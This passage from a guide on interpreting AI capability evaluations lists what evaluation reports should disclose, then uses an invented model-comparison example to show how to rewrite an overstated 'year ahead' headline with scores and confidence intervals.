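| Exact versions and dates | One name can cover several versions, and "the best model" soon goes out of date | The compressed version of GLM-5.2 it ran, but only product names for the US models |
| Selection rule | Without one, the evaluator could have picked the references after seeing the scores | A general aim of comparing with earlier frontier models, but no rule |
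| Scaffold and prompts | They can change the order of two models | The scaffold and Z.ai's mathematics prompt, but not the other models' prompts |
| Budget | A low limit cuts off long tasks | The limits, but not how many attempts reached them |
| Safeguards | Filters separate what a model can do from what customers can do with it | Full settings for both kinds of test |
| Copied and re-run scores | Copied scores may come from other conditions | Nothing, though V4 Pro's scores match those published in May |
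| Uncertainty | Readers can't otherwise tell a real gap from chance | Margins for nearly every score, but no paired comparisons |
| Missing data | Gaps and estimates can favour one side | One missing score without a reason, and one estimate without the size of the subset |
| Funding and access | Readers can judge who had influence over the evaluator | How it reached each model, but not the terms on which US developers switched off filters |

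A sentence or two would fill most of these gaps. If space is short, the report should prioritize the selection rule and the source of the reference scores, since outsiders can rarely work out either.

### Rewriting a headline

Take an invented headline, "Model A is a year ahead of Model B". Behind it is an evaluation from July 2026 that covered software, science and mathematics. The evaluators ran both models and four of A's predecessors with the same scaffold and budget, then placed them on a scale like CAISI's, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

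| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | March 1, 2025 | 800 |
| A-2 | June 1, 2025 | 880 |
| A-3 | September 1, 2025 | 930 |
| A-4 | December 1, 2025 | 990 |
| A | April 1, 2026 | 1150 ± 40 |
| B | June 1, 2026 | 900 ± 40 |

The headline writer chose A-2, the predecessor closest in score to B, and counted twelve months between their releases. But A-2 scored slightly lower than B, and the first model to reach B's score of 900 was A-3, which gives a lag of nine months. B's 95% interval runs from 860 to 940. A-2 was the first model to reach the lower end and A-4 the first to reach the upper end, so the lag could be from six to twelve months, before allowing for errors in the older models' scores.

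"Ahead" needs changing as well, because readers may take the lag as a forecast of when B's developer will catch up. For the two models themselves, the evidence is the gap of 250 points. It gives A about four times B's odds of solving a task, with a 95% interval from three to six times. That is a clear lead, and the new sentence should keep it:

"In July 2026 tests of software, science and mathematics, Model A clearly outperformed Model B. Model B scored about the same as models that A's developer had released roughly six to twelve months before Model B came out."

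A shorter headline could be "Model B level with rival's models from 6–12 months earlier, tests find". The evaluators could write "about a year" only if more precise results put B's whole interval above 800 and no higher than 880, because A-2 would then be the first match for every plausible score.
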